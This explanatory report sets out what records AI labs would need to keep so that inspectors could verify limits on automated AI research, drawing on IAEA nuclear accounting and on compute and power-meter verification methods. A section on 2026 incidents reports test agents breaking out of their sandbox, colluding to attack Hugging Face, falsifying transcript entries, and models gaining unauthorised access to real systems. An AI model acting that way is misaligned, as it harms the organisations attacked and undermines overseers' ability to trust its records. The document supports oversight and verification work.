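# Record-keeping duties for AI labs open to inspection: what to log, in what format, and for how long

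## Why does inspecting an AI lab depend on records made beforehand?

A record-keeping duty is a legal obligation to log certain events and keep the logs for a set time so that outsiders can check them later. Banks, stockbrokers and nuclear plant operators have such duties. AI labs, the companies and state bodies that develop frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), could have them too. These duties would matter most if governments agreed to restrict automated AI research, in which AI systems do research and development work that human researchers would otherwise do, such as writing training code, launching experiments and reading the results. A national or international inspectorate would then have to find out whether a lab had stayed within the limits.

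No treaty of this kind is in force as of early December 2026, so far as public reporting shows. The closest American measure is a pledge by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia to meet minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement about the pledge. Agreements between states deal with other matters. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists transport, energy and digital platforms among the declaration's subjects and mentions no limit on research. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that UN talks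 on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November without binding rules.

### What inspectors would look for

Suppose a treaty capped the computing that AI systems may use for research without a person approving each experiment. Inspectors would have to establish what had happened since their last visit: which experiments had run, who or what had launched each one, whether anyone had approved it, how many chips it had used, and whether the lab had left any experiments out of its account.

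A visit shows only the present state of a lab, so inspectors need earlier records to learn what its chips were used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes simple measures inspectors could take on site: count the chips, install cameras and make sure that declared chips do not leave. These measures establish where the chips are, but not what they did last month. A chip that ran a forbidden experiment on Monday night looks the same on Tuesday as one that spent the night answering customers' questions. A nuclear inspector can weigh and sample uranium that is still in the store, but a finished computation leaves only files, such as job logs, saved versions of the code and intermediate copies of the model. Once the lab deletes them, no sign of the experiment remains in the building.

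Some evidence survives outside those files, but it is weak on the points that matter here. Electricity meters show that the chips were busy, but Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell one kind of computing from another by power use when a well-resourced state wants to hide the difference. Past meter readings are also records that someone had to keep. The finished model may still be on disk, but nothing in it shows whether a person or an AI system wrote the code that trained it.

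Staff may remember what happened, and inspectors can learn about it through interviews and whistleblower programmes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as relatively simple and with precedents, but of unclear effectiveness, because they depend on how many people know a secret and how well they lie. Automation weakens these methods further, because fewer people see the work as AI systems do more of it.

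Permanent inspectors would help only from the day they arrived, and even then they would spend most of their time reading logs, because there is little else to watch in a data centre.

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose that at 6 p.m. a researcher asks an AI agent, a system that can write code and start computing jobs by itself, to make a small model learn faster, and then goes home. At 2:10 a.m. the agent changes the training code and launches an experiment on 512 chips. The experiment runs for six hours, using 3,072 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour). The agent compares the results with the previous run and keeps the change.

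A *record* is information about an event, kept so that someone can later check what happened. The note the researcher wrote the next morning and the saved copy of the new code are both records. A *log* is a record that software writes automatically when the event happens. Here the scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips, logs the start time, the number of chips and the account that requested them. The note's accuracy depends on the researcher's memory and honesty, while the log's depends on how someone configured the scheduler.

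A *declaration* is a statement the lab sends to the inspectorate about its activities, for example that agents launched 4,000 experiments in a quarter and used nine million chip-hours. The *retention period* is how long the lab must keep a record. If the period is 90 days and the inspectors come in the fifth month, the lab may have deleted the log line from 2:10 without breaking any rule.

A *schema* is the agreed list of fields in a record, with their meanings and permitted values. One field might be "launched by", with the permitted values "person" and "AI agent". Without this field, many systems would record only the account under which a job ran. If an agent worked under a researcher's account, the log would show the researcher starting a job at 2:10 in the morning, and an inspector would have no reason to suspect that the research was automated.

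### Four separate duties

A law can impose any one of the following duties without the other three.

| Duty | In the example | If the law leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Make a record | The scheduler logs the start time, the chips and the fact that an agent launched the run | Nothing exists to check, and nobody can recreate it |
| Keep the record | The lab stores the log line until the retention period ends | The lab may delete the line before anyone asks for it |
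| Report from the record | The lab includes the 3,072 chip-hours in its quarterly declaration | Inspectors have no claim to test |
| Open the record to inspectors | Inspectors read the log line and compare it with the declaration | The inspectorate has to take the declaration on trust |

Labs can start reporting and giving inspectors access on the day a treaty takes effect, but they have to start keeping records earlier. A lab ordered in June to hand over its logs from March can't do so if it never kept them. Missing records would do the most damage to limits based on an earlier level, such as a rule that labs may use no more chip-hours on automated research than they did the year before. Without logs from that year, inspectors couldn't check a lab's claimed usage, so each lab would in effect set its own limit.

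Duties to make and keep records expose a lab the least, because the files stay on site until a later law opens them to inspection. A government could therefore impose these duties on its own labs before reaching any agreement with other governments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a similar order for data centres. Auditors would first receive detailed, anonymised usage reports. Regulators might then carry out inspections, and the results "should tally with the usage reports".

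A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity trade outlet, describes how missing records cause problems for outside firms that test AI models on their own computers. When such a firm discovers a fault in its test set-up, its customers want to know whether their past runs used the faulty version. By then the logs may have "aged out", or there may never have been a record of which jobs adopted a configuration change. The commentary recommends a dated record for every run, with the version of the test environment, the network access actually in effect, the targets, the settings of the model and its safeguards, and an identifier for the stored evidence.

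### What the verification proposals take for granted

Most of the methods researchers have worked out for one state to check another's AI development begin with a list that the lab or data centre has already drawn up. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets others verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Baker and colleagues similarly have inspectors check that the declared, meaning self-reported, uses of computing comply with the rules and that no undeclared uses exist, either in known data centres or in hidden ones.

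Someone then has to test the list. Both groups discuss re-running part of a declared job and checking whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that all parties trust. The test works only if the lab still has the code, data and settings of the original job. A lab has its own reasons to keep these for a model that took months to train, but far fewer for one overnight experiment among thousands.

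Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which would make inspectors less dependent on the lab's own files. Security features built into AI chips could log traces of the chips' activity, network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure quantities such as power use. But these devices would record nothing from before they were installed, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise write that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of development. In the meantime they would often substitute physical access, which lets inspectors see the chips but not what the chips did before the visit.

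The rules these authors have in mind also differ from a limit on automated research. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. Scher and Thiergart work through three example goals: locating chips, ruling out large training runs, and confirming that model test results are authentic. An agent's six-hour job on 512 chips would be negligible under either scheme. A thousand such jobs might matter a great deal to a limit on automated research, but a threshold for large training runs would not detect them.

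*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify labs' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. The audits would cover AI systems that a lab uses only internally, which is where automated research would take place. Auditors would see training processes, compute allocation and governance records, and would interview staff. The paper defines four assurance levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out serious deception at the highest. The paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible. These audits also depend on records made beforehand, because an auditor can check last spring's compute allocation only if someone wrote it down and nobody has since deleted it.

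### What logs made possible in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's statement that it recovered about 17,600 actions, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters and dated them between 9 and 13 July, with the start and end times given to the minute. The company worked from logs in a code sandbox (an environment for running programs) that the agent had used.

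METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on fuller records. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the labs, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning of one agent, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. From these they established that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack, and they worked out the order of the main events.

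The two sets of records also led to different conclusions about the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked. Records that include reasoning as well as actions could be decisive in enforcing a limit on automated research, since the same training job may be routine maintenance or a step in forbidden research.

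The affair prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the other. Without transcripts of the test runs, the incidents might have stayed unknown. Anthropic says it "generally" stores such transcripts for benchmark tests.

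A later assessment by Anthropic shows how much the result depended on how complete the files were and how far back they went. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. The set included a fourth incident, from January. If the company had deleted transcripts after 90 days, the record of that incident would have been gone by early May. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the company found no other case of similar severity.

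The company also used the old transcripts to re-examine its explanation of the incidents. In July it had attributed them largely to operational failures, because its models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

Anthropic's first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which software can find easily. Inspectors of automated research would have no such obvious sign that an experiment was restricted research unless the schema had a field for it.

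METR also lists the gaps in the records it received. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing available. The investigators estimated these times and checked their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and more than 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, all of them small and easy to spot. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received the much larger set only on their third visit, after they had pointed out the gaps. OpenAI also set the period under study and could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the cuts it marks. An inspectorate enforcing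 a treaty would need a right to the same files, with the time of each action already recorded.

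## What must nuclear operators record, and how do inspectors use it?

For more than fifty years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material does not end up in weapons, has had the right to examine nuclear plants' records. A plant's government must make sure those records are kept. The rules come from a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's board asked for it to be the basis for negotiations with states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The treaty, in force since 1970, obliges those states to accept checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

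Accountancy is the main tool under INFCIRC/153, supplemented by cameras and seals. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares the method with financial accounting and stock control, but warns of "vast differences" between them. One is that a bank can count its money exactly, while a plant has to weigh and sample its uranium, and every measurement has a small error.

### The state's own accounting system

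INFCIRC/153 puts the first duty on the state, which must set up its own system of accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA must make full use of that system and avoid repeating its work, but it checks the system's findings with its own measurements. In practice, a national authority collects the figures from the plants and sends them to the IAEA, so it has a chance to find errors before an inspector does.

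The state needs procedures for measuring the nuclear material that arrives, leaves and remains, for estimating how wrong the measurements may be, and for handling cases in which sender and receiver weigh the same batch differently. It must also check that operators follow these procedures.

Full accounting begins when uranium pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment leaves the plant that produced it. Ore in a mine is outside the system. At a state's request, the IAEA also exempts small amounts, such as up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium weighted by its enrichment.

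### Balance areas and measurement points

Operators keep a separate account of nuclear material for each *material balance area*. This is a part of a plant, or often the whole plant, for which the operator can determine how much material enters or leaves in each transfer and how much is inside when staff take stock. A *key measurement point* is a place where the material is in a form that staff can measure, such as an entrance or a store.

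Guidance for states from the IAEA (2016) shows a typical reactor as one accounting area with three points for recording stock: the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel store. Three more points cover arriving fuel, changes in the core and departing fuel. A fuel factory may need three areas, one where staff check arriving material against the supplier's weights, one for processing and one for finished fuel. This division keeps a supplier's weighing errors out of the figures for the process.

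Operators do not report movements inside an area to the IAEA, but they usually keep separate balances for smaller zones to help locate a loss. A state may also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and out without studying the step itself.

### What operators write down

The accounting records show how much material there is. They contain every change in the stock, every measurement used in a stocktaking, and every later adjustment or correction. A reader must be able to use them to work out the *book inventory* on any day, meaning the last measured stock adjusted for all changes since.

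Operating records show how the operator arrived at these amounts. They include the calibration of tanks and instruments, the estimated measurement errors, the steps staff followed, in order, when they took stock, and what they did to find the cause of any accidental loss.

Both are based on *source data*, the original readings. Suppose a drum holds 50.0 kg of uranium oxide and a laboratory finds that a sample is 87.6% uranium. The accounting record then gives 43.8 kg of uranium. An inspector who doubts that figure needs the weight of the powder and the laboratory's percentage to check whether there is an error in the scales, the sample or the multiplication. For each batch (a quantity the operator handles as one unit), the records must also show the date of any change and the areas the batch came from and went to.

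Operators must keep all these records for at least five years. The minimum was two years under the older rules in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968).

### The reports and their deadlines

A state's first report lists all the nuclear material that its agreement covers, which gives the IAEA an opening inventory. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, the state sends three kinds of report for each balance area, all of which must be based on the records.

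| Report | Content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | Each receipt, shipment, loss or other change, batch by batch | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or the operator established it |
| Physical inventory listing | Every batch present at the stocktaking | Attached to the material balance report |
| Material balance report | Opening stock, total changes, book inventory, measured stock and the difference | 30 days after the stocktaking |

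*Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first deadline for software developers with an example in which a change on 17 June must be reported by 30 July. The state must report without delay any suspected loss above an agreed limit, and any change to seals or other barriers that would let someone remove material.

### Code 10, with one entry decoded

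Code 10, part of the detailed arrangements that each state negotiates with the IAEA, sets the format of the reports. Its oldest version dates from the 80-column punched cards of the early 1970s and limits a report to 99 lines and a batch name to eight characters. States could still use it in 2016. A version from the mid-1970s puts a three-digit label before each field and has few limits on length. The IAEA described an XML version as available in 2016, but Cain and colleagues still called it unfinished two years later.

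The IAEA's 2016 guidance includes a sample entry, in the labelled format, for spent fuel moving between two sites in an imaginary country, NN. The table lists the entry's main fields and their meanings, which come mostly from the IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017).

| Label | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | OI/NN;15 | Accounting entries from country NN, report number 15 |
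| 002 | 1/1 | Entry 1 of 1 |
| 003 | 20150124 | The state produced the report on 24 January 2015 |
| 010 | I | Inventory change report |
| 015 | 20141201/20141231 | The report covers December 2014 |
| 307 | NND1 | The balance area that is reporting |
| 309 | N | A new entry, not a correction, addition or deletion |
| 370 | NN/NN-B | The sender |
| 407 | 3 | Key measurement point 3 |
| 411 | RD | Domestic receipt |
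| 412 | 20141215 | The receipt took place on 15 December 2014 |
| 430 | B/Q/1/G | Physical form, chemical form, container, and irradiation status and quality |
| 446 | 045C8 | Name of the batch |
| 469 | N | Another area determined the weights |
| 470 | 1 | One item |
| 630, 670, 700 | 163257G, 1306G, 1498G | About 163.3 kg of uranium, including 1.3 kg of its fissile isotope, and 1.5 kg of plutonium |

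IAEA staff could check several things before travelling to the site. The date of receipt falls within the reporting period, and the report is six days ahead of its 30 January deadline. Area NN-B should have reported a shipment of the same batch with the same weights. According to Cain and colleagues, each area also numbers its reports, and the entries within them, in sequence without gaps. If report 15 arrives and report 14 has not, the IAEA knows that a report is missing. A state that later corrects the entry has to send a new one, marked as a correction, with the number of the entry it replaces, so the IAEA can see how the figure changed.

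The printed sample contains mistakes that such checks would find. Its table gives the uranium as 163,257 grams, but the finished line of code has 163,275. A comparison with the sender's report would reveal the swapped digits. The date of receipt in the same line has an extra digit and would fail a simple format check.

### Facility attachments

The codes in the sample, such as NND1 and measurement point 3, come from a *facility attachment*, a document that adapts the general rules to one plant. At least 180 days before construction begins, the state sends the IAEA the plant's answers to a questionnaire about its layout, material flow and accounting procedures. The state and the IAEA use these answers to agree on balance areas. The attachment then lists the areas and measurement points, what counts as a batch in each place, which codes the operator may use, and which modifications the operator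 must report in advance. Before a plant brings in a type of material that has no code in its attachment, the IAEA must be told.

Attachments also cover details that a general rule can't. For example, plutonium forms continuously in a reactor's core, where nobody can weigh it. The attachment specifies how operators calculate the amount from the reactor's operating data and report it, normally after the fuel has come out.

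### From agreement to domestic law

A safeguards agreement is between a state and the IAEA, so a government usually needs a domestic rule that binds the companies running the plants. The US rule is Part 75 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 75), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, to accept IAEA safeguards, but it has agreed to them for some of its civil plants.

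A domestic deadline can be much tighter than the IAEA's. Under *Inventory change reports*, a section of the NRC's Part 75, an operator that transfers material under IAEA safeguards must report the transfer to the NRC by the close of business on the next working day. In an example from Cain and colleagues, the report of a change made on 17 June would reach the NRC on 18 June, giving the government six weeks to check it before the IAEA's deadline. The NRC's instructions also include the IAEA's inventory change codes for use on the American transaction form, so nobody has to translate them later.

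The European Union's 2025 Euratom safeguards regulation imposes similar duties. It has separate annexes for reactors, enrichment plants, stores and other kinds of site, and another for the inventory change report.

### Material unaccounted for

About once a year, the operator measures everything in the balance area and compares the result with the books. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*:

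material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − measured closing stock

"Receipts" here includes material produced in the area, and "removals" includes known losses and measured waste. Take an area that opened the year with 120.0 kg of uranium, received 40.0 kg and sent out 35.0 kg. It should hold 125.0 kg, but the stocktaking finds 124.2 kg:

120.0 + 40.0 − 35.0 − 124.2 = 0.8 kg

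Whether 0.8 kg matters depends on the accuracy of the measurements. Suppose the error, as one standard deviation, is 0.2 kg for each of the two stocktakings, 0.1 kg for the receipts and close to zero for the removals. If these errors are independent, the error of the whole balance is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.3 kg

The missing 0.8 kg is therefore about 2.7 standard deviations. If no material had left and the errors were normally distributed, a shortfall at least this large would occur in about one in 260 balances.

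Inspectors need a threshold for deciding which shortfalls to investigate. They would investigate this one if the threshold were two standard deviations (0.6 kg), but not if it were three (0.9 kg). The lower threshold raises a false alarm in about one in 44 balances with no real loss, compared with one in 740 for the higher threshold. But the higher threshold misses more real losses. If 0.9 kg were actually missing, the measured shortfall would be below 0.9 kg half of the time.

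Someone who knew the threshold could take less each year. If 0.2 kg disappeared annually, a typical balance would show a shortfall of two-thirds of a standard deviation, which would not attract attention. Adding up several years' balances helps reveal such losses, and the IAEA does track the cumulative total. Each year's closing stock is also the next year's opening stock, so all but the first and last stocktaking errors cancel out. After eight years the error of the total would be √(0.2² + 0.2² + 8 × 0.1²) = 0.4 kg, while the expected shortfall would be 1.6 kg, or four standard deviations. By then, however, the operator could lawfully have discarded the original readings from the first few years.

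### What inspectors would do next

For a shortfall of 0.8 kg, inspectors would probably consider ordinary explanations first. The IAEA lists measurement error, underestimates of the material in waste, and material stuck in processing equipment. During a routine inspection, they have the right to check whether the reports agree with the records and to verify the explanations for material unaccounted for. They could trace the figure from the report to the accounting record and then to the source data, which would uncover a swapped digit or a shipment entered in the wrong month. They could then check the calibration records, measure the stock themselves, test the instruments and obtain duplicates of the operator's samples.

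On routine inspections, inspectors may access only the records and agreed points in the plant. They normally give between 24 hours' and a week's notice, but may make some visits unannounced. Routine inspections of a reactor are limited to 50 inspector-days a year.

If the state's information is still inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection. It must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement for access to further places. A dispute can go to the IAEA's board, which can call on the state to act at once if the matter is urgent. Under INFCIRC/153, the board may formally report a state without showing that anyone diverted material, if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Missing records can therefore lead to a report, so a state gains little by losing them.

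### What incomplete and late records have cost

The IAEA's 2016 guidance describes an unnamed plant in an unnamed state that processed highly enriched uranium. The plant's cumulative shortfall grew over several years, although yearly differences at such a plant should vary randomly around zero. The amounts of uranium-235 involved worried both the state and the IAEA.

The IAEA, the plant's operator and the national authority worked together to find the cause. The IAEA examined the plant's process data for sources of error and sent a team to watch how staff measured and recorded material. The operator looked for measurement biases, material held up in equipment and flows that nobody had entered, while the national authority audited the accounts. A major cause was that the plant's waste contained uranium it had neither characterised nor entered in its accounts. Until this uranium was traced,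 nobody could tell from the accounts whether it had gone into waste or been stolen. The discrepancy was resolved after the plant changed its procedures.

INFCIRC/153 lists the promptness of a state's reports, and how well they match the IAEA's own measurements, among the criteria for deciding how often and how thoroughly inspectors visit. Twice a year, the IAEA sends each state a statement on how timely its reports were and how long it took to correct earlier ones.

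Inconsistent records also take staff time. If an exporter names a batch in Cyrillic letters and the importer uses Latin ones, someone has to match the two reports by hand. According to the guidance, inspectors also need less time on site when a plant's own system uses the terms of Code 10.

### How long the system took to build

The IAEA's statute took effect in July 1957. The agency's inspectors made their first field inspection in 1962, according to its safeguards glossary (2022), and the first agreements modeled on INFCIRC/153 followed in 1972. Individual agreements could take years more to enter into force. The one with seven European Community countries dates from 1973 and took effect in 1977.

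Under INFCIRC/153, the state and the IAEA should try to have their detailed arrangements in force within 90 days of the agreement. Until they have settled which points routine inspectors may visit, inspectors can go to any place where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material.

A material balance covers only the material that a state has declared, so it would not reveal a secret plant. In 1997, forty years after the statute, the IAEA's board approved a model for additional protocols, which give the agency access to more places so that it can look for undeclared material and activities. States that accept a protocol must also declare where they carry out research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material. A general description is enough, and the IAEA is not allowed to check these declarations "mechanistically or systematically".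 These research declarations are the part of the nuclear system closest to a limit on AI research, and they give inspectors no quantity to balance.

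## Can an AI lab's computing be balanced like uranium?

Inspectors can balance a nuclear plant's material accounts because the material does not disappear, except through changes inside a reactor that operators can calculate. Uranium that leaves one balance area goes to another, ends up in the waste or is stolen, and staff who doubt a measurement can weigh the drum again.

The most valuable things in an AI lab can't be balanced like uranium. An engineer can copy code or a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without reducing the original, and can delete them without leaving any waste. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warns that once someone has trained a model in breach of a rule, others can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. A researcher who knows that a training trick works can take that knowledge to her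 next employer without copying a file.

Of the resources behind frontier AI, computing is the most like uranium. Baker and colleagues compare these resources by how specialised they are and how large a physical footprint they have. Electricity comes from big power plants but has many other uses, while datasets and algorithms take up little space. High-end AI chips are specialised and have a large footprint, so inspectors can account for them with less intrusion into unrelated business. Each chip also supplies exactly one chip-hour per hour, whatever its owner does with it.

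But nobody can store a chip-hour. An hour that a chip spends idle is gone, so there is no closing stock to measure, and the balance shrinks to a subtraction:

unexplained chip-hours = chips in service × hours − chip-hours of declared jobs

Inspectors can count the chips, but for the last term they depend on ledger entries and instrument readings made at the time.

### Weight snapshots

Much of the work on auditing AI development through its chips builds on Shavit's proposal. Under it, each AI chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The lab keeps a *training transcript* for every model, with the data, the settings and the checkpoints (intermediate copies of the weights). Inspectors take a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each snapshot. Inspectors and the lab then check, without exposing the lab's secrets, that training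 from the transcript would have produced that snapshot. To stop a lab from hiding chips, the countries that make them would track where they go.

Sampling works well against long runs on many chips. If a hidden run had left snapshots on 2,000 of a lab's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 150 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Short jobs are much harder to find. If each chip saved one snapshot a day at a random time, a six-hour experiment on 512 chips would leave snapshots on only about 128 of them, and a sample of 150 would have a 17% chance of including at least one of those.

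Shavit excludes small-scale training from the design and notes that many of the chips already sold lack the security features the design needs. The paper presents it as a set of open technical problems. Later proposals kept the transcripts but aimed for checks that don't depend on new chips.

### The chip registry and the job ledger

Compute accounting needs a registry of the chips and a ledger of the jobs they ran. Scher and Thiergart's version of the ledger contains everything needed to repeat a training run, including the seed of the random-number generator.

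Baker and colleagues also want independent evidence of how many chip-hours the chips supplied. They suggest putting electricity meters on the power unit that feeds each server and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. They regard counting chip-hours as the easy part, since the industry already bills by the chip-hour. It is harder to determine how many of those hours a declared job actually accounts for.

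### A month's balance for 100,000 chips

In this example, a lab has 100,000 chips in service for 30 days, or 720 hours. The split of its jobs into three uses is invented.

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Supply (100,000 chips × 720 hours) | 72.0 |
| Answering users' requests | 40.0 |
| Training large models | 20.0 |
| Research experiments | 8.4 |
| All declared jobs | 68.4 |
| Remainder | 3.6 |

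The remainder is 5% of the supply. To see how much computing a lab could hide in it, assume that a chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations (single additions or multiplications) per second. This is about a fifth of the peak speed that Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100 chip in a cost estimate.

3.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10¹⁴ ≈ 5×10²⁴ operations

The gap would pass 10²⁵ operations in two months. In just under four months it would reach 2×10²⁵, the figure Belfield gives for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

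The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips run at from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. At those extremes, the same 3.6 million chip-hours could produce about 3×10²³ operations or more than 2×10²⁵.

A fixed percentage would also be a poor tolerance. To rule out 10²⁵ hidden operations over six months, an inspectorate could leave at most 1.6% of this lab's chip-hours unexplained, but only 0.16% at a lab with a million chips.

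### Idle chips and failed jobs

Errors in weighing uranium can make a nuclear balance come out above or below zero, so inspectors can judge the result by how many standard deviations it lies from zero. That test doesn't work for computing, because even an honest lab always has a positive remainder from chips that wait for work, break down or lose hours when a job crashes. Inspectors have to find out what the remainder consists of instead.

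The lab can log ordinary losses separately. If it logged 2.1 million chip-hours as idle and 0.9 million as repairs, only 0.6 million would remain unaccounted for, enough for about 9×10²³ operations a month, or roughly half of the 10²⁵ limit over six months. A lab could log a hidden job as idle time, but an idle chip draws far less power than a busy one, so inspectors could check the entry against the server's power meter.

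The ledger should also name the chips that ran each job. A remainder of 3.6 million chip-hours could mean that every chip in the lab had 36 idle hours scattered over the month, which would be unremarkable. It could also mean that 5,000 chips appeared in no job all month and could have trained a model together. Inspectors can tell the two cases apart only from entries for individual chips.

Failed jobs are harder to check, because a crashed experiment uses power and may leave no result. If the lab keeps the last checkpoint from before the crash, inspectors can repeat part of the work. An unusual number of failures would justify asking for more evidence.

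### Inflated chip-hours

A declared job can contain hidden computing. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ operations but makes the chips perform 1.5×10²⁵. At the speed assumed above, the first figure takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and the second about 10.4 million. If the lab logs 10.4 million, the extra 3.5 million may be honest repetition or another job. That is nearly as much as the remainder in the earlier example, and the subtraction would not reveal a job hidden this way.

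One answer from Baker and colleagues is to credit each job only with the chip-hours an efficient lab would have needed. This penalises honest labs with slow software, because their accounts would show a gap even though they had hidden nothing. Inspectors could limit these false alarms by basing the standard on what labs achieve in practice, or by helping slow labs reach it. Baker and colleagues also consider estimating the number of operations from power use, and comparing a chip's power pattern with the one expected from the declared job.

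### False labels

If the lab in the example moved five million chip-hours from "research experiments" to "answering users' requests", its books would still balance. Inspectors can test such entries by re-running part of a job. For training, they pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, start from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether they reach the later one. For a model that answers requests, they repeat a random sample of requests and compare the outputs.

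Inspectors should sample the entries to re-run by chip-hour, so that large jobs come up more often. If 5% of the declared chip-hours were falsely described, and re-running always exposed a false entry, 60 random draws would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.5% were false, it would take about 600 draws to have the same chance.

Re-running does not always expose a false entry. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which a lab joins segments of different jobs into one record. Only the joins would fail a re-run, and they are rare enough that a random sample would probably miss them, so inspectors would need tests that take little computing to run on every segment. A lab could also submit code with unnecessary calculations that its chips never performed, which Baker and colleagues think would be especially difficult to counter. One strong defence is to make the lab process its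 training data in a verifiably random order, but this doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

Even a perfect match proves only that the computation took place, not whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. An agent plans experiments by running a finished model, which on a chip is the same kind of work as answering customers. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and running models too coarse for most of the rules they study, and a limit on automated research would need an even finer distinction.

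### What power meters add

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to use power readings without giving inspectors constant access to a lab's code. Inspectors would see the code only while they recorded how much power the chips drew during permitted work. After that, they would check only the power readings, and would look at the code again if the readings didn't stay close to this baseline.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip running a small language model. Kimpson built a detector using only readings from declared work, in which the chip either processed requests or sat idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, half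 of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

Detectors that learn from labelled examples of training have been less reliable when the training is disguised. Kimpson cites two such studies from 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector was 97% accurate and Rahman and Tajdari's 98%, but their detection rates for some unfamiliar disguises fell to 48% and 43%. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their rate to at least 98% by adding a second test.

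The baseline is the weak point of Kimpson's method. When it left out idle time, the alarm sounded almost constantly while the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice. But if a lab secretly trains a model while inspectors record the baseline, the detector can come to treat training as normal. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely, without any alarm on declared work. Someone therefore has to keep and protect the baseline recording, with a note of what the chip was running at the time.

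In practice, a meter is more likely to sit on a server rack or a whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. In simulated readings, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise required 93–267% more computing for the same result. Other loads with a similar rhythm also triggered the alarm, and nobody has tried the method on measurements from a real data centre.

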